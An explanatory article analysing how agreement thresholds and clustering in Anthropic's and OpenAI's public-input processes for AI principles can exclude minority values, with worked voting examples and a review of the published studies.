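# How support cutoffs drop minority values when public input shapes AI behaviour

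## What is a support cutoff, and how can it remove a minority's values?

Companies that build AI chatbots write down principles for how their models should behave. A document of such principles, which a developer trains or tests a model against, is called a model specification. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have also asked members of the public what the principles should be. Views that a developer gathers from many people to set rules for a model are called collective input.

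A support cutoff is the level of agreement a statement needs to become a principle. Somebody has to set one because people disagree and no usable document can hold everything they propose. A statement below the cutoff is left out, however much it matters to the people who back it. Small groups have fewer supporters, so their statements are the most likely to fall short.

### What the principles do

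A model specification mixes strict rules with looser guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on a model can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. A hard rule covers requests for help making a bomb, but a user can ask for a comic insult because the policy against abusive language is only a default. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and keeps revising it; its *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on what the company wants Claude to be, and Anthropic tries to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

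Principles steer a model because training compares the model's answers against them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of the original method, Constitutional AI. The model first learns from answers that have been revised against excerpts of the constitution. Then, in reinforcement learning (training by reward), an AI judges which of several answers fits the constitution better, and its judgments replace human reviewers' ratings. This is why principles written for the method tend to read like instructions to a judge, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A value that appears in no principle cannot directly affect these comparisons. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long text that explains its reasons, but the comparisons remain, as Claude uses the text to write training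 conversations and rank possible responses.

### One vote, several cutoffs

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to help choose ten principles by voting on 33 statements. Group A has 600 people, B has 300 and C has 100, and the members of each group vote alike. Everyone supports three of the statements. Each group also supports ten statements that nobody outside it supports. Some of the statements contradict each other. For example, one of A's would have the model put individual liberty before collective welfare, and one of B's would have it do the reverse. Real votes are messier, but this simplified example makes it easier to see what each kind of cutoff does.

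The simplest support cutoff is a fixed share of all participants. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) define it formally for any set of options that a society might accept or refuse. With n voters and a required share α, an option passes if at least αn voters approve of it. They leave the value of α to the application, so 90% might suit one setting and 40% another. They also prove that fixed-share rules are the only ones with these four properties: each option's result depends only on the votes about that option; who casts which vote doesn't matter; options that every voter values equally get the same result; and an extra approval never hurts an option. Fixed-share rules are appealing because a participant can tell whether a statement passed by looking at its vote count.

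At a 50% cutoff, a statement in the example needs 500 approvals. A's ten statements have 600 each and the three shared ones have 1,000 each, so these thirteen pass, and none of the statements specific to B or C do. The 400 people in B and C get only the three statements that everyone approved. Their approvals of their own statements are what election scholars call wasted votes, meaning votes for something that wins nothing because it falls below a threshold.

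At 85%, A's 600 approvals no longer suffice. Only the three shared statements pass, and seven of the ten places stay empty. At 10%, a hundred approvals are enough and all 33 statements pass, including A's principle about liberty and B's principle about welfare. An AI judge applying the first would reward one answer, and the same judge applying the second would reward the opposite one. Between these settings the outcome moves in steps:

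| Cutoff (share of all 1,000) | Shared | A's | B's | C's | Total passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Above 30%, up to 60% | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 23 |
| 10% or lower | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33 |

No cutoff gives B or C a few principles of their own on a list of ten, because B's statements pass only when at least 23 statements do, and C's pass only when all of them do. Choosing a different cutoff would therefore not fix the problem. It can change which groups lose, but it cannot divide the ten places among the groups.

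There is still a respectable case for a cutoff as high as 85%. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones, because people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs, and building in one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. One way to find fair principles is to look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that everyone can endorse for their own reasons. Gabriel was not writing about vote counts, but a high cutoff is a rough way of finding such principles. In the example, it spares B and C from living under A's ten.

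Gabriel also saw that widely supported principles can give limited guidance. Rights against being harmed, for example, rule out a limited class of actions and do not tell a system which goals to put first. Principles that give more guidance attract less agreement. People may also agree less than they appear to. They can all endorse "fairness" while disagreeing about whether it concerns only how a system treats people or also who ends up better off. If the three shared statements are similarly open to interpretation, the 85% cutoff has partly selected for vagueness.

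### Agreement in every group

A developer can instead require a level of agreement within each opinion group, a set of participants whom an algorithm has grouped because they vote alike. If the requirement is half of every group, a statement needs 300 approvals in A, 150 in B and 50 in C. Only the three shared statements meet this requirement, so in this example requiring 50% in each group produces the same list as a cutoff of 85% overall.

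Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a related rule in *Collective Constitutional AI*, when Anthropic built a constitution from public input. Their score, group-aware consensus, multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in the opinion groups. No rate can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the lowest rate, and a statement can reach a minimum score only if every group's agreement rate is at least that high. In the example, each of A's statements scores 1 × 0 × 0 = 0.

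One extra statement best shows the difference from a fixed share. A and B support it, and everyone in C strongly opposes it. It has 900 approvals, so it clears an 85% cutoff. Dong and colleagues point out that an approval score cannot separate scattered, lukewarm disapproval from the shared objection of a cohesive minority. A hundred people who slightly dislike a statement and have nothing else in common leave it with the same score as C does. Group-aware consensus can separate these cases, and it gives the extra statement a score of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

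This protection has two limits. First, it works only if the algorithm identifies C as a separate group. If it places B and C together in one group of 400, agreement there is 300 out of 400 and the statement scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, which may well be enough. Second, C gains only the power to keep other people's principles out. C's own ten statements also score zero, because A and B do not support them. The rule is therefore good for a small group that mainly wants to be left alone, but no better than an 85% cutoff for one that wants the model to do something in particular.

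### Cutoffs that nobody sets as a number

A limit on length creates a cutoff even if nobody announces one. The developer ranks the statements and fills the available places from the top, so the score of the last statement admitted becomes the cutoff. With ten places and a ranking by overall support, the three shared statements go in first, followed by seven of A's ten. The cutoff is then 60%, and a tie-break decides which three of A's statements are left out. Again, none of B's or C's own statements are included.

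Under a length limit, whether a statement is included also depends on what else people submitted. If there had been ten statements with universal support, they would have filled the list and made the implied cutoff 100%. A, a majority of the participants, would then have lost all of its own statements, even if nobody had changed their mind. A cutoff set at a fixed share of support avoids this problem, but Huang and colleagues' cutoff came from a length limit, which they took from the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution.

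The remaining kind of cutoff is a reviewer's decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people. OpenAI turned participants' preferences into proposed changes to the Model Spec and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". A reviewer can reject a statement that all 1,000 people support and could, in theory, accept one of C's.

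There can be good reasons for this. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that the survey data did not directly show, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. But no level of support guaranteed that a proposal would succeed, so a participant whose view disappears at this stage cannot tell from the votes alone why it was dropped.

### Three ways to lose a view

Sometimes nearly everyone rejects a statement. Among the submissions that Huang and colleagues excluded for low overall agreement was the idea that AI should be an ordained minister, and leaving that out hardly seems unjust. But low overall agreement can mean either that a minority group shares a view or that a few scattered people do. Each of C's statements has 10% support, and so would a statement that appealed to a hundred people spread across all three groups. Huang and colleagues' low-agreement list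 also includes a statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Given American politics, this could as easily be the settled position of a minority as a stray opinion, and the overall figure cannot show which.

A view can also fail a cutoff because one group supports it and another rejects it. Two of the statements that Huang and colleagues excluded for lack of consensus across opinion groups were near opposites. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. A view excluded this way may have many supporters. In the example, A's statements fail an 85% cutoff even though 600 people support them.

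Other views never reach a vote. Moderators in the same experiment removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model had no way to do so. In OpenAI's survey, the company chose the prompts in advance and participants ranked sample answers to them, so a concern that matched none of the prompts had little chance of coming up. Lowering the cutoff would rescue views that lost a vote but not those that never had one, and there is no record of how much support those would have had.

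### Silence and prohibition

When a statement fails, it is left out of the document, but its opposite is not added. If A's principle about liberty and B's principle about welfare both fail, the specification has no principle on the matter, and training on it does not deliberately push the model in either direction. If A's principle passes and B's fails, as happens at a 50% cutoff, B is worse off than if both had failed, because training now rewards answers that B's members object to. One principle that passed in Anthropic's experiment reads "Choose the response that is least scary". For people who enjoy horror stories, that is a rule against something they value, which is a different loss from having no principle in favour of horror.

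How much a rule harms a group that disagrees with it depends on whether users can override it. Under OpenAI's scheme, a user can get the model to depart from a default by asking, but not from a hard rule. A group that disagrees with a default can therefore still get what it wants, provided its members know they can ask. Having no rule leaves more room for the group's values than either kind of rule does, but the model's behaviour then depends on what it has learned elsewhere.

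Beltoft and colleagues propose labelling every provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. For a contested provision, the document would include the minority's wording alongside the main wording and note who advanced it and why. An underdetermined provision would deliberately and openly leave a question to be worked out when the model is in use. A support cutoff on its own doesn't mark anything as contested or underdetermined, so a reader of the finished document cannot tell whether everyone rejected a missing view, the groups split over it, or nobody ever asked about it.

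Beltoft and colleagues' strongest reason for keeping the losing positions is that a constitution which stores only winners "cannot be audited for capture". If the developer in the example repeats its vote every year with a 50% cutoff and ten places, B and C lose all twenty of their statements each time. The published document lists ten principles with majority support and does not show that 400 people wanted anything else.

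## How did Anthropic's public constitution of 2023 choose its principles?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the winning rules, which may have been the first time a language model's principles came from a public vote. Huang and colleagues published the votes, the code and a long list of their own judgment calls, so readers can trace how 1,127 statements became 75 principles.

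### Recruiting, voting and moderating

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample by race. They also screened for familiarity with AI by requiring participants to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilot runs without this screen had produced confused and off-topic submissions.

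The screen probably kept out many people who knew of ChatGPT but had little interest in it, and we cannot tell from the votes what those people would have wanted. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement than having both read about it and talked about it.

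Participants voted on one statement at a time and could add their own after 30 votes. Together they cast 38,252 votes, which comes to about 38 each. (The published average is 34 per person, which does not fit these totals.)

The researchers started the vote with 21 examples of their own, known as seed statements, to show people what a usable statement looked like. Seven drew on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude. Others covered contested subjects, including two nearly opposite statements about the common good and individual liberty that later failed for lack of consensus. The clearest clash in the published results is therefore between two sentences that the researchers wrote and the public only voted on.

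The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions using criteria set in advance and removed three in four, leaving 275 statements. This was far more than the support cutoff later removed. Much of this moderation excluded nobody's views, since the moderators were taking out duplicates and nonsense. They also reworded statements where they could, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users". Other removals took more judgment, and Huang and colleagues wrote in their first account of the experiment that "reasonable people can disagree with our decisions". For example, the moderators rejected a statement that would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI, a view about AI policy that some people sincerely hold.

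### From votes to opinion groups

The vote ran on Polis, open-source software for collecting opinions from large numbers of people. Participants can agree with a statement, disagree or pass, but cannot reply to one another. Organisers in Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to look for common ground among taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers on regulating Uber.

As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), the software starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because hardly anyone sees every statement, so Polis fills them with that statement's average vote. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes.

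Polis then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the two directions along which people's votes vary most and places each participant by those two alone. People who vote alike tend to end up close together. Polis groups the participants on the map with k-means clustering, which picks a centre for each group, assigns every participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best-separated groups.

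Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, one with 708 members and the other with 386. The total of 1,094 seems to include people whom the researchers later removed as invalid.

In the Uber conversation, the two-dimensional map left out nearly three quarters of the variation in people's votes, since the first direction captured 22% and the second 6.2%. A small group that differs from everyone else on only a handful of statements adds little to the total variation, so its members may be scattered among the larger groups. Polis also forms at most five groups, so if a population has six or seven, Polis has to merge some of them.

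### What the score counts

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each one is to agree with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates. The added 1 and 2 keep a group's estimate at one half when nobody in it has voted, and pull it towards one half when only a few people have. A popular statement can therefore fail because few people saw it. Anthropic's experiment ended up with a cutoff of 0.723. With two groups, a statement that every voter agrees with fails that cutoff if only four people in each group have voted on it, because it scores (5/6)², or 0.69. With five votes in each group, it scores (6/7)², or 0.73, and passes.

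In the formula, "all votes" includes passes, so passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it. Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement, and in each group 80 agree and 20 pass. The score is (81/102)², or 0.63, and the statement fails the cutoff although nobody opposed it. If Polis left passes out of the total, the score would be (81/82)², or 0.98.

Counting passes this way is defensible, because a principle that a fifth of the public is unsure about has less backing than one that everybody endorses. But it disadvantages values that matter greatly to a few people and are unfamiliar to the rest. Most voters have no view on how a chatbot should discuss the dietary rules of a small religion, for example, and their "unsure" votes count against the people who do.

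Passes also affect which statements people see. Polis chooses the next statement partly at random, but gives more weight to those with a high share of agreement and a low share of passes. It adds a bonus for new statements and for those that help place people on the map, then squares the resulting weight. All else being equal, a statement with 80% agreement and 5% passes is about 26 times as likely to be shown next as one with 30% agreement and 50% passes. A niche statement that gets little agreement and many passes early on therefore has few chances to recover.

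### Where the cutoff came from

The researchers chose a cutoff that matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, without first deciding how much agreement a principle needs. That constitution had 95 distinct ideas spread over 58 principles, so they took the public's statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. They did this mainly to reduce risk, because they had not changed their training method and did not know how it would handle a document of a very different length or density. It also made the two constitutions easier to compare.

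The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723, so more than half were excluded.

If two groups agree with a statement at equal rates, it needs about 85% agreement in each to score 0.723. *Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, gives a statement with 70–80% support in every group as an example of what the score tends to favour. Even with 80% support in both groups, such a statement would score 0.64 and miss Anthropic's cutoff.

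A fixed cutoff also gets harder to reach as the number of groups grows, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. To reach 0.723, an idea with equal support in every group needs about 90% agreement in each if there are three groups and 94% if there are five. In practice, a length limit would offset this by lowering the cutoff. If Polis had found five groups, nearly all the scores would have been lower, including that of the 95th idea.

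The scores were less precise than the cutoff, which was set to three decimal places. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139, with roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, chance can easily move a score near the cutoff by 0.05 in either direction. The median was about 0.02 below the cutoff, so many statements probably lay within 0.05 of it. A second sample of a thousand Americans might well have agreed on honesty and kindness again but produced different principles lower on the list.

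Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no "true" reference point existed for the threshold, and they mention alternatives, such as keeping every statement and weighting it in training. It seems more troubling that a document written by Anthropic's employees determined how many of the public's ideas could become principles. If that document had contained 130 ideas, dozens more public statements could have become principles with the same votes.

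### What got in and what did not

The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions to an AI judge. They weren't sure that merging was right, because although it stopped popular ideas from gaining extra weight through repetition, keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion more faithfully. For small groups, merging was clearly better, because ten versions of "be unbiased" would otherwise have taken ten places in the constitution.

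Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the final 75 principles. About half of its concepts overlap with the staff-written constitution. The public version puts more stress on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more of its principles encourage good behaviour instead of warning against bad behaviour.

Some of the principles have very little content. The judge is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone could vote against these principles, but they give a judge very little help in choosing between two answers. Gabriel described this trade-off between agreement and guidance.

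Huang and colleagues give only a few examples of statements that failed. Among those with low overall agreement were "AI should not give advice" and "AI should have emotion". The seed statements provide a better test, because all 21 are known and moderation is unlikely to have removed statements that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial. Of those, only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles. The other seven concerned:

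- respect for non-Western perspectives
- the needs of marginalised communities
- historical injustices and systemic bias
- free speech
- the common good over individual preferences
- individual liberty over collective welfare
- support for democracy

At least ten of the 13 seeds without that tag have a counterpart, so the researchers' guess about what would divide people predicted fairly well what would disappear.

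Public input can leave out people whom a company's staff had chosen to protect. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution, which only Americans voted on, has none.

On the other hand, the public list has a principle that the staff-written one lacked, which is to choose responses that are "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Most participants presumably had no disability, but they voted for it anyway. A minority's interests can pass a high cutoff when nearly everyone else sympathises, but the cutoff is a problem for minorities whose values others reject or have never thought about.

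Huang and colleagues read the votes more optimistically. They computed a polarisation index for each statement, which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when votes split evenly between agreement and disagreement. The median was 0.25, and they suggest that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides". A statement scores 0.25 when 87.5% agree and 12.5% disagree. That is low polarisation, but a consistent minority of one person in ten could still be outvoted every time. Because the index is calculated separately for each statement, it cannot show whether the same people dissent each time.

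### Who gets a veto

Small and colleagues describe the score as a way to respect minority dissent, and it works for groups that the algorithm detects. How well it works for anyone else depends on how Polis clusters them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, group A has 600 members, B has 300 and C has 100. Suppose 95% of A, 95% of B and 60% of C agree with a statement. If Polis finds all three groups, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.54, and the statement fails. If it merges C into B, the merged group has 345 supporters out of 400, so the score is 0.95 × 0.86, or 0.82, and the statement passes with the same votes.

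The table compares this with a statement that nobody in C supports, at a cutoff of 0.723. It omits the small correction for low vote counts.

| Groups that the algorithm finds | 60% of C agree | Nobody in C agrees |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.54, fails | 0, fails |
| A, and B with C | 0.82, passes | 0.68, fails |
| A with C, and B | 0.86, passes | 0.77, passes |

The last column is worrying because all of C's hundred members reject the statement, yet whether it becomes a principle depends on which larger group the algorithm happens to put them in. They can block it if they make up a quarter of a group of 400, but not if they make up a seventh of a group of 700.

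When the algorithm does detect C, the group's veto is stronger than most people would expect. A statement with 95% support in both A and B still needs just over 80% support in C. Twenty dissenters in C can therefore block it, even though they are 2% of all participants and the other 80 members of C want it. I doubt anyone would deliberately choose a rule that gives one group of 100 this veto and gives no protection to a group of the same size that the algorithm fails to detect.

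The score still gives no group a matching power to add a principle. At Anthropic's cutoff, a statement that every member of C wants needs at least 72.3% agreement in A and in B. Support from a small group counts for slightly more per person. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 60 people across groups of 70 and 30 support a statement. It scores 0.36 if they make up 60% of each group, and 0.43 if they are 30 people from the large group and all 30 from the small one. But this only helps a statement that the large group mostly likes already. Rules that would guarantee a small group some principles of its own work differently.

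The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges that the group-aware consensus score "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like". Blair and colleagues applied the method to a survey in which French voters marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of voters, from across the political spectrum, but group-aware consensus ranked him 11th out of 12 because of how the clustering had divided the voters.

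They also tested how missing votes affect the ranking, since most votes on Polis are usually missing. They hid part of the French data, recomputed the ranking and compared it with the full-data ranking. The Polis score became noticeably less reliable once more than half of the votes were missing. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the ranking tended to run opposite to the full-data ranking when little data remained. In Anthropic's experiment, at least 86% of the possible votes on the 275 statements were missing.

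That comparison is probably too harsh on Anthropic. The French surveys had only 12 and 16 candidates, so a voter with 85% of their votes hidden had about two left, and the method drops anyone with fewer than seven. Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each, which gives the algorithm far more data. The French test is still a good reason to check Anthropic's clustering. The data are public, so anyone can rerun the clustering with three, four or five groups and see which principles change.

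Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single map with measures that split participants by whether they approve of each statement in turn, then average a statement's score over all the splits. The resulting rankings were much more robust to missing votes. But a small group would lose its veto, because an objection that appears in only a few splits lowers the average only slightly.

### What the model did differently

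Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time, one with the public constitution and the other with the staff-written one. Everything else was the same, including the training data and the random seed, so that any difference between the models would come from the principles.

The clearest difference was in social bias. Huang and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether each model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. They suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but with only one model per constitution, it is hard to trace an improvement to a particular principle.

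The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language understanding and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the model with the staff-written constitution scored 72.4% and 85.2%. People who compared their answers found them about equally helpful. The model with the staff-written constitution did slightly better on harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

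Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, even though it was trained on the public's own principles. Huang and colleagues think the principles on impartiality made the model decline to give an opinion more often, and a refusal doesn't resemble anybody's survey answer. If they are right, the drop is little evidence of whose values the model absorbed. The test also sorts people only by political ideology, so it would not reveal a loss for a group that shares a religion or way of life.

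Individual answers show the effect of particular principles more directly. The model with the staff-written constitution wrote a very scary story about death when asked for one, but the public model, trained to prefer the "least scary" response, declined. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was not, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.

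### The limits that the researchers admit

Huang and colleagues say that their sample was small and covered one country, and that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. They did not ask participants how important each principle was to them, so a mild preference counted as much as a deep conviction. Participants did not deliberate with one another or see examples of how a principle would change a model's answers. People who agreed on a principle may have disagreed about how to apply it. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They did not break the votes down by demographic group, both to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

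The AI judge compares responses to a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, which the researchers call "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can't have much effect if few of the prompts involve disability. So even a minority value that passed the cutoff might not have shaped the model.

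### What Anthropic has done since

Both organisations presented the experiment as a beginning. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic left room for future work on who takes part, how to put the constitution together and how to evaluate the model. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project said it hoped developers would build such processes into their main models.

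Anthropic used at least one of the public's ideas in a product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution.

Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution differently. Anthropic names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Expert review can catch things that a vote misses, as the four principles on non-Western cultures suggest, but it gives the public no way to propose a principle or see how much support one had.

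In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of people's hopes and fears about AI. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) puts the number of participants at 81,000, in 159 countries. That is about 80 times as many people as voted in 2023, and from far more places. However, they were all Claude users, and they described their experiences and wishes instead of voting on rules. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic says that it turns findings from such research into changes to Claude's behaviour. Its staff decide which findings to act on, so the study has no published cutoff that participants could check their views against.

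## Where do minority views drop out when OpenAI uses public input?

Anthropic's participants voted on proposed rules, so even the statements that failed have a recorded score. OpenAI instead asked people to compare chatbot answers, then inferred rules from their choices. A minority view can drop out at more points in this process, and at most of them nobody counts how many people held it.

By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits the pilots with some of that month's changes to the Model Spec but doesn't identify which ones. The study OpenAI published in August 2025 is much better documented. To follow a view through that study, suppose that 50 of its 1,000 participants want a chatbot to explain the religious background whenever somebody asks about a religious community's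 customs. The group is invented, but one of the study's real prompts raises this issue.

### Few people saw each question

OpenAI recruited English readers in 19 countries and let them explain their choices in their own language. The published data cover 1,012 participants, including 362 in the United States, 142 in Mexico and 136 in South Africa. Only 38 lived in India and ten in Japan. Nine of the 19 countries had at most 19 participants combined, so a view common in one of those nine might have had only one supporter in the study.

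Each participant reviewed between five and 20 of roughly a thousand synthetic prompts, so about 17 people saw each one. The researchers aimed the prompts at parts of the Model Spec where people's values might differ, such as fairness, objectivity, erotica and political manipulation. If prompts were assigned at random, a group making up 5% of participants would have nobody on about 42% of the prompts and only one person on another 37%. From a single prompt, a researcher can't tell whether a lone dissenter shares a group's view or just has an unusual taste. To find the group, a researcher would have to compare the same people's choices across many prompts, as Polis does with votes. OpenAI didn't report grouping participants this way.

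Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. Three represented different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. Participants can use a ranking to express preferences only about the ways those answers differ. If none of the four gives any religious background, the 50 people who want it cannot ask for it by ranking. They can still ask for it in their written explanations, or in the criteria for a good answer that they were also invited to write.

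### Comparing people with the Model Spec

Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their preferences with it by building the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers by how well they fitted the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

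An average of 80% could mean that everyone agrees with the ranker four times out of five. It could also mean that 900 people agree with it 84% of the time and the other 100 only 40% of the time, so those 100 disagree with it more often than not. OpenAI broke agreement down by section of the Spec, but this breakdown, like the polarisation index in Anthropic's experiment, cannot show whether the same people keep disagreeing.

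The ranker is also an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained it on human preference data and thinks this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Where the wording is vague, the ranker may favour whatever most people tend to like. Measured agreement would then be higher than the text justifies, and wording that causes trouble for a minority might never show up as a disagreement. OpenAI's example of vague wording is the instruction that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which different rankers could reasonably apply in different ways.

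### Turning disagreements into proposals

OpenAI looked for changes where the gaps between the participants and the ranker were largest, and concentrated on preferences that were "shared across the crowd". It did not publish a percentage of support above which a preference counted as shared. This was probably the hardest step in the process for a view held by one participant in 20 to get through.

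The researchers tried two ways of writing proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and reran the ranker with each change, keeping those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. Suppose that of every 100 people, five want religious background, 30 prefer answers without it and 65 have no preference. A change in favour of the five moves the ranker away from the 30, so overall agreement falls and the method rejects the change. If the 30 had no preference either, agreement would rise a little. The method can therefore help a small group when nobody objects, but it can easily miss a small improvement on a few prompts when it starts from the biggest gaps.

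In the other method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then classified participants' written explanations as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each change. This method gives a small group a better chance of influencing the changes, because the researcher can take up a good argument that only one person made. The researcher also caught things that the automated method missed, inferring for one conversation that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But the outcome depends on what one reader notices, and OpenAI expects the method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

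Looking for shared preferences makes sense if the aim is one set of defaults for everyone, but the study deliberately asked about subjects on which people differ. In nearly half of their assessments, participants said the right answer depended on a person's values or culture. OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a limitation of the study and accepts that sometimes "no single default will satisfy everyone". It leaves the problem to future research, which might consider several sets of defaults.

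### Internal review

OpenAI's staff sorted the remaining proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec was already meant to say but worded loosely, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different. Staff weighed each proposal against safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical questions such as whether a model could reliably infer what a user intends.

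The fullest account of individual decisions comes from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). It covers three proposals:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever topic, politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to its audience | Not adopted | Substantial risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
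| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's earlier intentions, but safeguards need more research and product work |

OpenAI probably adopted other changes too, since OwnYourAI calls the first "one of the adopted changes". That change was fairly small. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text keeps this condition and states explicitly that the subject of the content makes no difference.

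The two proposals known to have failed at this stage were popular. According to OwnYourAI, "many participants" favoured tailored political content and "a large share of the crowd" supported allowing erotica. The company considered these proposals too risky or premature. There is no public record of reviewers also rejecting something that only a small group wanted, and few such proposals probably reached them because the process had earlier focused on shared preferences.

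Some kind of review was justified because participants judged answers one prompt at a time, without weighing one principle against another. Someone could support erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. The concern about political targeting has also lasted, as OpenAI's campaigning rules prohibit "individualized or segmented campaign messages" even when a person checks them first.

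OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The participants have no comparable role, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them. It could have done so, since the earlier pilots had shown proposed rules to people.

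Proposals were also less likely to succeed when they applied to higher levels of the Spec's order of authority, which has the hard rules at the top. Public input therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

### CoVal and the criteria people wrote themselves

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published another part of the same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It gives the criteria that participants thought people should use to judge answers to each prompt. A list of such criteria is called a rubric, and CoVal is short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics". The researchers present it mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, so a view missing from it may still influence ChatGPT. But *CoVal* shows, in much more detail than the August study, what happens to particular views when somebody condenses them.

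After ranking the four answers, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that an answer should meet the criterion, and a negative one meant that it should avoid doing so. The size of the number showed how much the participant cared, which Anthropic's experiment did not measure. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

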